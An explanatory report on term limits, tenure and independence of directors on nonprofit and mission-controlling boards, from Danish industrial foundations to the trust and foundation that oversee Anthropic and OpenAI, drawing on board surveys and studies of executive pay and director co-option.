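# Term limits and director tenure on nonprofit and mission-controlling boards

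## What do terms, term limits and tenure mean on a board that guards a mission?

A board of directors or trustees holds final authority over an organisation. Its members appoint and dismiss the chief executive, approve the largest decisions and carry the legal duty of oversight. In an ordinary company, the shareholders choose them. Charities have no shareholders, and neither do foundations or trusts set up to hold a company to a stated purpose, so the sitting members usually decide who serves on the board and for how long. This is true of thousands of charities, the foundations behind some of northern Europe's largest firms and, with variations, the bodies that oversee two leading AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI.

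### The vocabulary

A term is the fixed period a board member serves before leaving or being reappointed. A term limit caps the number of terms or years one person may serve, either in a row or over a lifetime.

A board can have terms without term limits, though people often confuse the two. Under the Iowa Code, a nonprofit director's term may not normally exceed five years, but directors may serve successive terms, so someone could lawfully serve for thirty years over six terms. The California Corporations Code's *§ 5220* caps a term at four years, or six where the corporation has no voting members, and sets no maximum number of terms. In North Carolina the default term is one year, and the North Carolina General Statutes' *§ 55A-8-05* also allows successive terms. These laws limit the length of each term and leave the total length of service to each organisation. BoardSource, a US body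 that advises nonprofit boards, recommends that they add a limit. According to its *Terms and Term Limits*, the most common arrangement is two consecutive three-year terms, which makes the limit six years.

When a limit applies only to consecutive terms, a break in service may restart the count. A cooling-off period is the minimum length of that break. BoardSource suggests that boards consider letting outstanding members return after a sabbatical year, which on the common pattern would allow a person to serve six years in every seven. Cooling-off periods also apply to former executives. Under the Danish recommendations on foundation governance, which the LEO Foundation's *Recommendations on foundation governance* (2026) sets out, a former executive does not count as independent until three years after leaving the job.

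Tenure is the time a member has served so far. A member two years into a second three-year term has a tenure of five years and will have served six years when that term ends. Average board tenure is the mean of the members' tenures on a given date, sometimes counting only outside directors.

An age limit requires members to leave at a set age, however long they have served. The Danish recommendations call for one, and the LEO Foundation, the parent of the drugmaker LEO Pharma, sets its limit at 75. An age limit restricts length of service only loosely, since a member who joins at 50 could stay for 25 years. It is more restrictive where people join late in their careers, as they tend to on Danish foundation boards.

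Staggered terms end in different years, so that only part of the board comes up for election at any one time.

### When a term ends and nobody leaves

A director whose term expires does not necessarily leave the board. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, each director holds office until a successor is elected and qualified, or until the director resigns or is removed. Lawyers call this the holdover rule. Delaware also applies it to corporations without stock, unless their certificates provide otherwise, and the Iowa and North Carolina statutes contain much the same rule for nonprofits. Nonprofit Issues' *Irregularities occurred during election, does incumbent president remain in office?* praises the equivalent rule for officers as a way to avoid vacancies when organisations fail to act on time. Without the holdover rule, a board that forgot to hold its election could lose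 the quorum it needs to elect anyone.

The same rule can blunt a term limit. A limit worded as a ban on re-election prevents a new term, but on the plain wording of these statutes the member stays until colleagues choose someone else. If they are slow about it, or cannot agree, six years becomes seven. California lets an organisation's articles or bylaws switch the holdover rule off, and a drafter who wants the seat to fall vacant on a fixed date should write that in so many words. (These are corporate statutes. For a body that takes the form of a trust, the first place to look is the trust agreement.)

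Under the Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders*, any stockholder or director of an ordinary company may ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to order an overdue annual meeting. The right arises 30 days after the date set for the meeting, or 13 months after the last meeting if the company set no date. A neighbouring section gives any member of a nonstock corporation a similar right when a board election is missed. If a corporation has no voting members other than its directors, nobody outside the board has this right.

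### Boards without outside electors

A mission-controlling board controls a company or charity for a stated purpose rather than for owners' profit. Its members, who may be called directors or trustees, guard that purpose. The best-studied examples are nonprofit entities that hold a controlling stake in an otherwise conventional business, which Hansmann and Thomsen (2018) call industrial foundations in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*. When they wrote, such foundations controlled a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest corporations, including Maersk, Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk. In the United States, the Milton Hershey School Trust has held a majority of the votes in the Hershey chocolate company for nearly a century. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees elect a majority of the company's directors, is a similar body, as is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that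 appoints and can remove the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company.

Shareholders in an ordinary company can decline to re-elect a director when the term ends. Under Delaware law, a majority of the votes can also usually remove a director mid-term without giving a reason, though removal normally requires cause if the board has staggered terms. Some nonprofits have voting members with comparable powers, but most do not. The Nonprofit Law Blog's *Starting a Nonprofit* explains that a self-perpetuating board elects its own new members and re-elects sitting ones, and that state laws generally do not stop members from voting for themselves. When a reader complained that local directors kept one another in office year after year, Nonprofit Issues replied that the practice was permissible.

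Regulators seldom hold nonprofit directors to account. Arom (2020), in *Members as Monitors*, calls a nonprofit "an agent in search of a principal" and describes the threat of enforcement against its directors as vanishingly rare. The Danish authority can replace foundation directors only for gross violations, which do not include poor management. Hansmann and Thomsen knew of one recent case in which it had done so.

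Some mission-controlling boards, however, have outside electors, which makes a term limit less necessary. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the entire board of the Carlsberg Foundation, whose members serve five-year terms, according to the foundation's *Good foundation governance* (2026). Some founders reserve seats for their descendants or for an outside organisation.

On a self-perpetuating board, the end of a term is the one regular occasion for asking whether a member should stay. The European Law Institute's *European Enterprise Foundation Model Law* (2025), a template for national legislation on foundations that own companies, proposes renewable five-year terms partly for this reason. Under the model law, removing a member mid-term requires grounds such as financial impropriety or clear unfitness, while declining to renew a term requires no accusation. But colleagues still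 have to decide against renewal, and the drafters expect many members to be reappointed several times. A term limit removes that decision. Apart from an age limit, every other cause of departure (resignation, illness, death, scandal) comes at no set time, so a term limit may be the board's only routine source of change.

A term limit's strength depends on who can amend it. In California, a bylaw that lengthens directors' terms needs the approval of the voting members, but some corporations have no voting members. A self-perpetuating board that put its limit in ordinary bylaws may be able to repeal it. Under the European model law, a limit in a foundation's charter is harder to remove, because a public authority or court must approve changes to the charter.

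None of this proves that boards without outside electors govern badly. Arom thinks nonprofit directors are often disengaged and ineffective, but Brakman Reiser (2003), in *Dismembering Civil Society*, finds that voting members also face serious obstacles as monitors, and accepts that a self-perpetuating board suits many nonprofits best. The European Law Institute adds that outside electors can capture a board and compromise its purpose. Hansmann and Thomsen report that Danish foundation-owned companies have been roughly as profitable as other Danish companies, which is some evidence against the view that directors perform only under threat of removal. But profit is a poor measure of fidelity to a mission, and in a charity or an AI developer, fidelity is harder to observe than profit.

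### How fast a board turns over

Suppose a board has N seats, new members arrive at even intervals, and everyone serves the full L years that the limit allows. Each seat changes hands once every L years, so N/L members leave each year. On any given date, the members' tenures are spread evenly between 0 and L, so the average tenure is about L/2, or half the total time each member serves. If a board's average tenure is four years, its members may well stay for eight.

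On a nine-seat board where each member serves six years, an average of 1.5 members leave each year (9/6), and sitting members have served an average of 3 years. If each member serves nine years, one leaves each year (9/9), and the average is 4.5 years. With staggered three-year terms, three terms expire each year in both cases.

| Nine seats, three-year terms | Six years of service | Nine years of service |
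|---|---|---|
| Members who leave each year | 1.5 | 1 |
| Members reappointed each year | 1.5 | 2 |
| Average tenure | 3 years | 4.5 years |
| Members with under two years' tenure | 3 | 2 |
| Time for five of the nine seats to change | 3.3 years | 5 years |

Real boards depart from this steady state. Early resignations lower the average tenure, and holdovers raise it. A new board is furthest from it, because nine founding members who start together all have the same tenure. Their average rises by a year every year, and an unstaggered six-year limit would remove all nine at once. Founders can avoid this by giving the first members terms of different lengths. Under Delaware's scheme for staggered company boards with three classes of directors, the first class's term ends at the next annual meeting, the second's a year later and the third's a year after that. BoardSource advises that no more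 than half the terms, and preferably no more than a third, should expire together.

Turnover also changes a board less than these figures suggest when existing members choose the new ones. On the same assumptions, a member who leaves after full service, whether six years or nine, has seen every other seat change hands and has had a vote on all eight remaining colleagues.

### Too close to management, or too dependent on it

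Guardians who serve for a long time may become loyal to the managers they oversee. They have approved the strategy and often helped choose the chief executive, so they may find it hard to condemn decisions that were partly their own. Newcomers might ask awkward questions, but BoardSource warns that a small, long-serving group can concentrate power and intimidate new members. Under the Danish recommendations, members who have served twelve years no longer count as independent but can stay on the board, and at least a third of the board should be independent. Hansmann and Thomsen offer some indirect support for keeping boards at a distance from management. Across 110 Danish companies, they found better performance where the foundation's structure encouraged its directors to judge the company as an owner would. They suggest that such boards may more easily avoid co-optation by management, or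 that their directors may identify more strongly with the founder's wishes, but their data could not separate the two explanations. The finding is also about structure, so it does not establish that long service reduces a board's distance from management.

The opposite worry is that guardians who serve briefly depend on management for what they know. A new member learns the business largely from the people whose work the board is supposed to judge, and Delaware law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explains that the LTBT's trustees may request information from Anthropic but that the company may withhold some of it. A trustee who does not know that a document exists is also unlikely to ask for it. Some organisations reject fixed periods of service for similar reasons. The Danish foundation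 HumanAct sets none, and its *Recommendations on Foundation Governance* argues that continuity is essential to a deep understanding of the mission. *If no lifetime CEO, why not no lifetime directors?*, from Nonprofit Issues, favours terms of two to four years but calls limits on their number arbitrary, because they remove some of an organisation's best leaders when those people could help most. Turnover gives the worry some force. Under a strict six-year limit, a chief executive who stays for ten years will outlast every guardian who was on the board when they started. Seven years after management makes the board a promise, none of the guardians who heard it will still have a seat, and a current guardian who wants to check it must go to the minutes or to management.

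## How common are term limits on nonprofit boards, and how are they written?

Most of the nonprofit boards that answer surveys have term limits, and the usual limit among American nonprofits is six years. Estimates of the share with limits range from 54 to 75 percent. The best-documented estimates come from respondents who chose to take part, so they are only a rough guide to nonprofits in general. Term limits remain rare at US public companies, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (2025).

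### The BoardSource figures

BoardSource has surveyed nonprofit boards since 1994, when 63 percent limited the number of consecutive terms a member could serve. The share was 58 percent in 1999 and 2004, and 73 percent in 2012. BoardSource's *Leading with Intent* put it at 71 percent in the 2015 edition, based on responses from more than 800 organisations in the summer of 2014. The 2017 edition put it at 72 percent, based on responses from 1,378 chief executives and 381 board chairs between May and July 2016. For that edition, BoardSource invited 22,708 people from its own network and also circulated an open link, so fewer than 8 percent of those invited responded. People who join a governance adviser's network may also be more inclined than most to follow its advice to have limits.

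BoardSource now gives a much lower figure. According to its guidance page, updated in November 2026, 95 percent of boards have terms and 54 percent have term limits. The page cites "the most recent Leading with Intent", but the numbers match those in the 2021 edition, so they probably describe boards as they were several years ago. It is also unclear whether the 54 percent is a share of all boards or only of those with terms. If it is only of those with terms, about 51 percent of all boards have limits.

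It is hard to believe that the fall from 72 to 54 percent reflects boards dropping their limits. A quarter of the boards with limits in 2016 would have had to drop them within a few years, which normally takes a bylaw amendment, and no other survey points to a wave of such amendments. BoardSource does not follow the same organisations from one edition to the next, and it warns that its samples differ and that it has not compared them statistically. The series has jumped before, falling nine points between 1996 and 1999 and rising ten between 2004 and 2007.

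A changed sample is therefore the more likely explanation, but adding more small organisations could not have caused the fall alone. In the 2017 edition, 67 percent of organisations with budgets under $1 million had term limits, compared with 78 percent of those with $10 million or more. At those rates, even a sample of only small organisations would have had a rate of 67 percent. A different mix of charities, foundations and associations could not explain the fall either, because the rate was at least 69 percent in every group. Either BoardSource reached different sorts of boards within each group, or it asked the question differently, or practice did change to some extent, and the published figures don't show which.

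BoardSource ran a new survey between June and August 2026, and its first brief covers terms and term limits. BoardSource's *Overview of LWI Participants* describes a sample of 468 public charities, 40 percent of them with annual incomes below $1 million. The sample excludes foundations, which BoardSource will cover in a separate report, and organisations that classified themselves as associations. These exclusions should have little effect on comparisons, since the share of charities with term limits in the 2017 edition was 73 percent, almost the same as in the whole sample. A larger problem, which BoardSource acknowledges in its *Survey collection*, is that the respondents are again a convenience sample. In 2012 BoardSource drew a national random sample as well as a sample of its own members, and repeating that would do more to establish a trend than another survey of volunteers.

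### Other surveys

Two recent American surveys cover wealthier organisations. *Nonprofit Board Member Term Limits*, by the investment adviser CAPTRUST, reports that 66 percent of the nonprofits in the firm's 2025 survey of endowments and foundations had formal limits. C3 Nonprofit Consulting Group found limits at 75 percent of the 63 private and community foundations it surveyed in 2025–26. Even a random sample of 63 would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so the two results are compatible.

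Canadian charities were less likely to have limits in May 2026, when a Carleton University project polled them for CICP's *Board Recruitment, Renewal, and Resilience*. About 41 percent had no limit for board members, and 40 percent had one and always followed it. The remaining fifth presumably either sometimes ignored their limit or were unsure of the answer. If so, up to a third of the charities with a limit did not reliably follow it. The American surveys count written rules, so they may overstate how many boards make members leave.

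| Survey | Respondents | Date of responses | Boards with term limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoardSource, 2015 edition | More than 800 US nonprofits | Summer 2014 | 71% |
| BoardSource, 2017 edition | 1,378 US chief executives | May–July 2016 | 72% |
| BoardSource, current guidance | US nonprofits | Probably before 2021 | 54% |
| CAPTRUST | US endowments and foundations | 2025 | 66% |
| C3 Nonprofit Consulting Group | 63 US foundations | 2025–26 | 75% |
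| CICP | Canadian charities | May 2026 | 59% at most |

### The usual clause and its variants

In the 2017 BoardSource survey, 61 percent of boards had three-year terms. Forty-two percent had a limit of two terms in a row, and 6 percent had a limit of four or more. Foundations tend to allow longer service. In the C3 Nonprofit Consulting Group survey, their most common limit was three three-year terms, or nine years.

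A minimal clause for the six-year version might read:

> Each director serves a term of three years. No person may serve more than two terms in a row. A person who has served two terms in a row may stand again after one year off the board.

Small additions to this wording change its effect a good deal. *Should Your Nonprofit Adopt or Revise Board Term Limits*, guidance from the accounting firm GBQ, mentions allowing one extra term in special circumstances and capping total service at six to nine years, followed by a year off. A cap on years includes the partial term served by someone who joins mid-term to fill a vacancy, whereas a limit on terms may let that person serve the rest of that term and then two full ones.

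| Variant of the two-term rule | Longest possible service |
|---|---|
| Lifetime cap, no return | 6 years |
| Return after one year off | 18 years out of 20 |
| Part of a predecessor's term does not count | Almost 9 years in a row |
| One extra term in special circumstances | 9 years in a row |
| A member who becomes chair at the end of year six may serve two years as chair | 8 years in a row |

The last variant exists because offices have their own terms, separate from board terms. According to BoardSource's *Term Limits* (2016), chairs most often serve up to two one-year terms, while vice chairs, secretaries and treasurers most often serve one-year terms without limit. BoardSource sees a case for keeping a treasurer in place, since specialised knowledge is hard to replace. But if the treasurer must be a director, the board limit still applies, and the treasurer will leave after six years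 unless the bylaws make an exception. Some drafters may also want to exempt a founder, but that would remove the limit for the person colleagues are likely to find hardest to refuse.

An emeritus seat, an honorary position without a vote, is a more limited exception. BoardSource suggests it for outstanding members who have reached their limit, and GBQ recommends it as a way to keep their knowledge. The clause should specify whether emeritus members receive board papers and attend closed sessions. If they do, new members can ask them what an earlier board decided and why, but may also keep deferring to them.

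### Phasing in a limit

Suppose a nine-seat board adopts a six-year limit when every member has already served longer than that. All nine must leave at the same time, either immediately if past service counts toward the limit or six years later if it doesn't.

The board can avoid both outcomes by drawing lots. It divides the members into three groups of three, whose current terms end after one, two and three years. When a group's term ends, some of its members leave and the others serve one final three-year term. New members get the usual two terms.

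| Year after adoption | Terms that end | Original members who leave | Members who begin another term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

No more than two people leave in any year, and from the seventh year the pattern repeats with the newcomers. The drawback is that one original member stays for six more years. A board that worries most about losing knowledge could skip the lottery and give the later departure dates to the members who know most. If it worries more about entrenchment, it might have those members leave first.

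Boards that don't stagger their terms end up improvising. Bill Altavilla, an adviser at CAPTRUST, sits on a board where four members, a majority, joined in the same year and were due to leave together. The board passed a resolution offering them two more years, and two accepted. This solved the immediate problem but showed how easily a board can suspend its own limit. If the limit is in the bylaws, the board may also need to amend them. Even a board with well-staggered terms needs to allow for unexpected resignations. Altavilla's colleague Eric Bailey describes boards on which a quarter of the members reached their limit just as another quarter resigned, which he saw often during the pandemic.

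### What the law requires

CAPTRUST notes that some states have rules or guidelines on nonprofit term limits, but the four state laws described earlier let each organisation decide how long a director may serve in total. Federal tax law does too, since section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code, which sets the conditions for a charity's tax exemption, does not mention board terms.

State law can still restrict the form a limit takes. California caps the length of each term, so a charity there could allow three three-year terms but not a single nine-year term. A charity with voting members could not adopt even a single six-year term. These caps restrict anyone who wants guardians to serve one long term so that they never have to seek reappointment.

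Voluntary codes can go further than statutes. The 2020 edition of the UK's Charity Governance Code let trustees serve beyond nine years, but it asked the board to review any such reappointment with particular rigour and explain it in the annual report. Such a rule lets a board keep valuable members but makes it publicly justify doing so, which a self-perpetuating board otherwise seldom has to do.

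### What practitioners argue

The surveys show how common limits are, and BoardSource is careful to call its data descriptive. Its 2017 edition contains no objective measure of how well organisations perform, so the case for or against limits has to come from elsewhere. Much of it comes from experience. (There is also academic research on nonprofit performance, which a later section takes up.)

Advocates value term limits above all as a polite way to remove board members. BoardSource says limits ease out passive, ineffective and troublesome members, among others, and warns that without limits some members stay for 20 or 30 years. Altavilla has seen boards give a seat to a major donor, regret it, and then feel too indebted to ask the donor to leave. No survey measures how often this happens, but the account is believable, and the problem should be worse on a self-perpetuating board, where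 nobody outside the board can ask a member to leave.

Bailey also says that members feel "relieved" to have a limit, and that people agree to serve more readily when they know the commitment will end. BoardSource's data cast some doubt on the first claim. In the 2017 edition, 79 percent of chief executives and 82 percent of chairs agreed that most of their members were eager to stay for the maximum time the bylaws allowed. The claim and the data could both be true, since someone might want to serve six years and no more. But the answers suggest that members treat the limit as the normal length of service, so a board that chooses nine years over six should expect most members to stay for nine.

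Some data support the claim that term limits make boards more diverse. CAPTRUST cites a study in the *Alabama Law Review* that found a strong negative correlation between incumbency and board diversity, but a correlation cannot show that limits would help. In BoardSource's surveys, the share of board members who were white fell only from 86 percent in 1994 to 84 percent in the 2017 edition, although the share of boards with limits rose by nine points. This is weak evidence because the samples changed, but it is consistent with the objection that departures change little if boards keep recruiting from the same circles.

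Sean Kosofsky, a consultant to nonprofits, argues against term limits in *Nonprofit Board Term Limits*. He says most nonprofits are small and struggle to find committed board members. In his view, a nonprofit that has found and trained a member who attends meetings, raises money and recruits others should not have to remove that person after six years. He adds that members in their last permitted term may become less accountable. He offers no data for these claims, and he makes an exception for established organisations with plenty of good candidates.

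Kosofsky's premise about recruitment has support. In the CICP survey, 63 percent of small Canadian charities found it difficult to recruit board members, compared with 40 percent of large ones, although only 48 small charities answered. Across charities of all sizes, 58 percent had an empty seat. American boards report similar trouble. In the previous edition of BoardSource's survey, summarised in the Nonprofit Law Blog's *2026 Leading with Intent Survey* (2026), boards blamed a shortage of interested people, a lack of the right skills and the time that service takes. Small organisations are also less likely to have term limits, as Kosofsky would advise. None of this shows that limits make small charities worse off. One Canadian respondent drew the opposite lesson, complaining that when recruitment is hard, members stay "much longer than is healthy" for the board.

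The recruitment argument is weaker for a large foundation. In the C3 Nonprofit Consulting Group survey, 60 percent of foundations paid their board members, while 1 percent of the organisations in BoardSource's 2017 edition paid a salary. A foundation that can offer money and prestige should be able to replace a good member every few years.

Kosofsky would keep fixed terms but drop the limit on how many a member can serve. At the end of each term, the chair, the executive director and the member would decide together whether the member should serve another, using a written board agreement as the standard. This may be enough for a small charity, but it depends on colleagues being willing to tell one another to leave, and advocates of limits doubt that they are. On a board that exists to hold management to a mission, it would also give the executive director a say in who stays on the board.

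## Do directors become less independent the longer they serve?

Some directors probably do become less independent over time, but research on listed companies does not show that length of service is the main cause. Studies disagree about whether long-serving directors pay chief executives more or less. The most careful study suggests that whether a director joined the board before or after the current chief executive matters more than length of service, and long-serving directors are more likely to have joined before. Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies whose shareholders elect the board, so it applies to foundations and trusts only by analogy.

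### How long service might erode independence

The most familiar explanation is that directors and managers become friends over years of meetings, and people find it harder to challenge someone they like. Vafeas (2003), in *Length of Board Tenure and Outside Director Independence*, calls this the management-friendliness hypothesis and contrasts it with an expertise hypothesis, under which long service is a sign of commitment and competence.

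South Korea offers an unusually direct test because listed companies there must publish how each outside director votes. *Outside Director Tenure Limit* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2023) examined 637 companies in 2018 and 2019, just before the country introduced a compulsory cap on tenure. Directors who were due to pass six years' service by early 2020 voted against 0.067 percent of proposals, compared with 0.150 percent for their colleagues. The gap remained after the study controlled for differences between directors, boards, companies and types of proposal. But these rates represent only about 15 votes out of 22,454 by the long-serving directors and 28 out of 18,611 by the others, so a few contentious meetings could account for much of the difference. Voting records also exclude objections that lead management to withdraw a proposal before the vote, and long-serving directors may be better placed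 to raise them.

Speaking up may not get harder with time. *The effects of director tenure on monitoring and advising* treats oversight as a social risk, focusing on what directors feel they risk with colleagues and the chief executive when they raise concerns. A newcomer with no standing on the board may feel that risk more than a veteran does.

Directors may also defend past decisions because they made them, but *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) found the opposite for the choice of chief executive, which directors should be especially reluctant to turn against. Companies oversaw the chief executive more strictly when more of their independent directors had already been on the board when the chief executive was appointed. Directors might still be attached to an old strategy or acquisition, which the study did not test.

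Then there is the value of the seat itself. Yermack (2002), in *Remuneration, Retention, and Reputation Incentives for Outside Directors*, found that board members at the most successful Fortune 500 companies earned millions of dollars within five years. Mielcarz and Osiichuk (2025), in *The Independence–Tenure Tradeoff in the Boardroom*, suggest that a steady fee gives directors a reason to go easy on management, and that directors who have built up large shareholdings may tolerate accounting that flatters the share price. They add that companies can lawfully give directors consulting work or donate to their favourite charities. Most of these temptations exist from the first day, however. They would grow with service only if the seat became more valuable or the director's other prospects shrank. Most charities pay their board members nothing, so there the attachment would have to be to status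 or to the work. (Pressure from the people who decide on reappointment is a separate matter, which a later section covers.)

Attachment can also make a director stricter. Ying Dou, a finance researcher interviewed in UNSW BusinessThink's *In praise of holding on to your board members*, argues that after 15 years a director's reputation is closely tied to the company's, which gives the director a reason to work hard to protect it.

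Finally, a board can become less critical without any director changing their views, if the critics leave sooner than the others. Suppose 50 critical and 50 agreeable directors join various boards in the same year. Each year a fifth of the remaining critics leave, out of frustration or because colleagues ease them out, but only a twentieth of the remaining agreeable directors do. After nine years about 7 critics and 32 agreeable directors remain, so critics have fallen from half the group to less than a fifth. These rates are invented, but the mechanism is plausible. Mielcarz and Osiichuk cite research suggesting that some directors who worry about their reputations resign when they see trouble coming instead of confronting it.

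The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If long service makes directors less independent, a term limit replaces them with people who have not yet been affected. If critics are leaving early, a limit removes the last few critics along with everyone else, and critics among the newcomers begin leaving early too. In that case, protecting critics from removal would do more good. Researchers would have to follow the same directors over time to tell the two explanations apart. The Korean comparison did not do this, and the main pay studies look at whole boards or committees.

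Long-serving directors also tend to be older, which makes the effects of tenure hard to separate from those of age. Masulis, Wang and colleagues, in *Directors: Older and Wiser, or Too Old to Govern?*, found that older independent directors in the United States attended fewer meetings and sat on fewer key committees, and that companies with such directors had weaker oversight in areas including executive pay. If age rather than tenure is the cause, an age limit would address the problem more directly than a term limit.

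### What executive pay shows

Researchers cannot observe independence directly, so many study chief executives' pay. Chief executives usually want higher pay, and an independent board has a reason to resist.

In a study of companies on the Forbes lists in 1994, Vafeas found that directors with at least 20 years' service were almost twice as likely as other directors to have an occupation that tied them to management. They were also more likely to sit on the nominating and pay committees. Companies with such a director on the pay committee paid their chief executives more, especially where the chief executive was powerful. But a powerful chief executive could have secured both a friendly committee and a high salary, and data from one year cannot rule that out. The finding about occupations also suggests that some of these directors were close to management from the start.

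Mielcarz and Osiichuk studied a far larger sample of 3,141 listed companies in 59 countries between 2003 and 2018. They measured excess tenure, the board's average tenure minus the length of one term. Each additional year of excess tenure went with about 0.7 percent more executive pay, or roughly $98,000 at the sample's average of $14 million for a company's senior executives. The quarter of companies with the longest excess tenure, averaging 11 years, paid 4.3 percent more than the rest. The link was about as strong on boards where more than 83 percent of directors were formally independent as on boards where fewer than 70 percent were.

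Mielcarz and Osiichuk also tested whether boards cut pay when earnings disappointed. Pay fell by about 6.1 percent in the third of companies with the shortest excess tenure, about 1.3 percent in the middle third, and about 4.3 percent in the third with the longest. The middle figure was too small to distinguish from zero. They take the difference between the shortest and longest thirds as a sign that long service weakens accountability. But if accountability weakened steadily with tenure, the cut in the middle third should have been between the other two.

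In a study of companies in many countries, managers were slightly less likely to leave those with long-serving boards. Each additional year of excess tenure, which is the board's average tenure minus the length of a director's term, was associated with about 4 percent lower odds of a senior departure in a given year. Long-serving directors may protect managers, but it is equally possible that settled companies keep everyone longer. The study did not control for how long the chief executive had been in office, and its estimates rest partly on differences between companies. Term length also affects the measure, so a board with an average tenure of eight years has an excess of seven years if its directors serve one-year terms and five if they serve three-year terms. National election customs may therefore affect the results, particularly if they correlate with national pay levels.

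Dou, Sahgal and Zhang (2015), in *Should Independent Directors Have Term Limits?*, found the opposite association. They studied large, mid-sized and some smaller American companies between 1998 and 2013, and counted independent directors with at least 15 years' service. One more such director on the pay committee was associated with about 3.2 percent less pay for the chief executive. These long-serving directors also attended more board meetings and joined more committees. Selection may have contributed to these results too, because companies have good reason to keep their most effective directors and let the others go.

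Coles and colleagues found that longer average director tenure went with lower pay at companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American companies of all sizes. Tenure was a secondary question in their study.

| Study | Companies | Measure of long service | Executive pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vafeas | Forbes-listed, 1994 | A director with 20 or more years on the pay committee | Higher |
| Mielcarz and Osiichuk | 59 countries, 2003–2018 | Average tenure beyond one term | 0.7% higher per year |
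| Dou and colleagues | S&P 1500, 1998–2013 | One more director with 15 or more years on the pay committee | 3.2% lower |
| Coles and colleagues | S&P 1500, 1996–2010 | Average tenure of directors | Lower |

The studies may disagree partly because their thresholds differ. In *Zombie Board*, Huang and Hilary (2018) found that the quality of pay decisions rose and then fell as average tenure lengthened, as did company value (discussed in the next section). Dou and his colleagues put the best length of service at 21 years, but did not test this in their paper. If the decline begins that late, directors with 15 years' service could still be strict, while many in Vafeas's group could already be past their peak. This would reconcile the American results, but it is a guess made after the fact.

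### Before or after the chief executive

Coles and colleagues offer a different explanation. Chief executives usually have some influence over who joins the board, and directors may feel loyal to the person who helped bring them in. Coles and colleagues therefore call a director "co-opted" if the director joined after the current chief executive took office. A board's co-option is the share of its members who did so:

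> Co-option = directors who joined after the chief executive took office ÷ all directors

(In nonprofits, "co-option" often means any appointment made by the sitting members, which is a different thing.)

Across the S&P 1500, an average of 47 percent of directors were co-opted, meaning they joined the board after the chief executive took office. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share (32 percentage points) was associated with 7 percent higher pay for the chief executive, about $345,000 a year. The link between poor share performance and dismissal was also almost two-thirds weaker. The proportion of formally independent directors explained little of either outcome. Independent directors who joined after the chief executive behaved much like other co-opted directors, while those who joined before were associated with lower pay and a greater readiness to dismiss the chief executive.

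This evidence is stronger than the evidence on tenure for two reasons. Coles and colleagues compared each company with itself at different times, which removes fixed differences between companies, such as a generous pay culture. They also controlled for the chief executive's time in office, since co-option rises almost automatically as a chief executive stays and earlier directors leave.

Some other change within a company could still have raised both co-option and pay. To address this, Coles and colleagues studied a 2002 rule change. To strengthen oversight, the New York Stock Exchange and NASDAQ began to require a majority of independent directors on every board. Companies that fell short generally added new independent directors, who were all co-opted by definition, so the rule raised co-option. The researchers compared these companies with ones that already complied, to account for the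 reforms' other effects, and found that co-option still raised pay. The effect on dismissals was less certain, and the effect on investment, which they also measured, was no longer statistically significant.

The pay effect estimated this way was nearly four times the original one, so its direction is more credible than its size. Bowen argues in *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* that chief executives find ways to blunt board changes forced on them. If powerful chief executives chose the new directors, the rule change was not a clean experiment. Co-option may also have benefits, such as innovation, which *The bright side of co‐opted boards* examines.

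Two directors with the same tenure can look very different on this account. Suppose one sits on board A and the other on board B, and both joined in 2016 and have served ten years. Board A's chief executive took office in 2022, so the director had served six years by then and had a vote on the appointment. Board B's chief executive took office in 2014 and may have suggested the director. Each board has nine seats, three held by directors who joined in 2016 and six by directors who joined after the current chief executive took office.

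| | Board A | Board B |
|---|---|---|
| Director's tenure in 2026 | 10 years | 10 years |
| Years alongside this chief executive | 4 | 10 |
| Past a nine-year line | Yes | Yes |
| Co-opted | No | Yes |
| Co-option of the whole board | 67% | 100% |
| Co-option once the three ten-year directors leave | 100% | 100% |

A nine-year limit would remove the only three directors on board A who were appointed before the current chief executive took office. Co-option would rise by 33 percentage points, which on the estimates above is associated with about 7 percent higher pay for the chief executive. On board B, co-option would not change, but replacing the long-serving directors might still help if their friendship with the chief executive also grows with time. Coles and colleagues have some evidence on this from recalculating co-option so that longer-serving directors counted for more. If co-opted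 directors grew more loyal over the years, this version should have predicted leniency better. It predicted dismissals slightly better but pay less well, so whether loyalty deepens after appointment remains open.

Co-option may also explain why Dou and colleagues found that long-serving directors held pay down. In the sample that Coles and colleagues used, half of chief executives had been in office for six years or less, so a director with 15 years' service had usually arrived before the chief executive. Mielcarz and Osiichuk accept a version of this point, suggesting that directors who outlast chief executives may have better access to information and that the greater danger comes when both stay for a long time.

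The measure has limits for boards that guard a mission. If a founder still runs the organisation, every director may have joined after the founder became chief executive, and co-option is then 100 percent however strict the board is. If a foundation controls a company and the company's chief executive has no part in choosing the foundation's trustees, a trustee's date of appointment is weak evidence of whether the trustee is independent of management. A better test is whether management proposed the trustee, could have blocked the appointment or had a close tie to the trustees who made it.

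### The nine-year line

Some governance codes presume that a director loses independence after a set number of years but let the board argue otherwise. The best-known is the UK Corporate Governance Code, which Brookings' *The trend towards board term limits is based on faulty logic* describes as "comply or explain": a listed company that keeps a director beyond nine years must explain why long service has not compromised the director's independence. The threshold is 12 years in France and in the Danish foundation recommendations. Australia's stock exchange council proposed a nine-year threshold and then dropped it. UNSW BusinessThink reports that 76 of the 357 non-executive directors at the country's 50 largest listed companies had already served that long.

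Nine years can become the normal length of service even where a board could keep a director longer by explaining why. The Co-op, a British retailer owned by its members, replaced its senior independent director when his nine-year term ended in November 2023. According to Board Agenda (2024), another director was due to leave the following June for the same reason. Boards have an incentive to treat nine years as a limit because replacing someone on schedule is easier than defending a colleague's independence in public.

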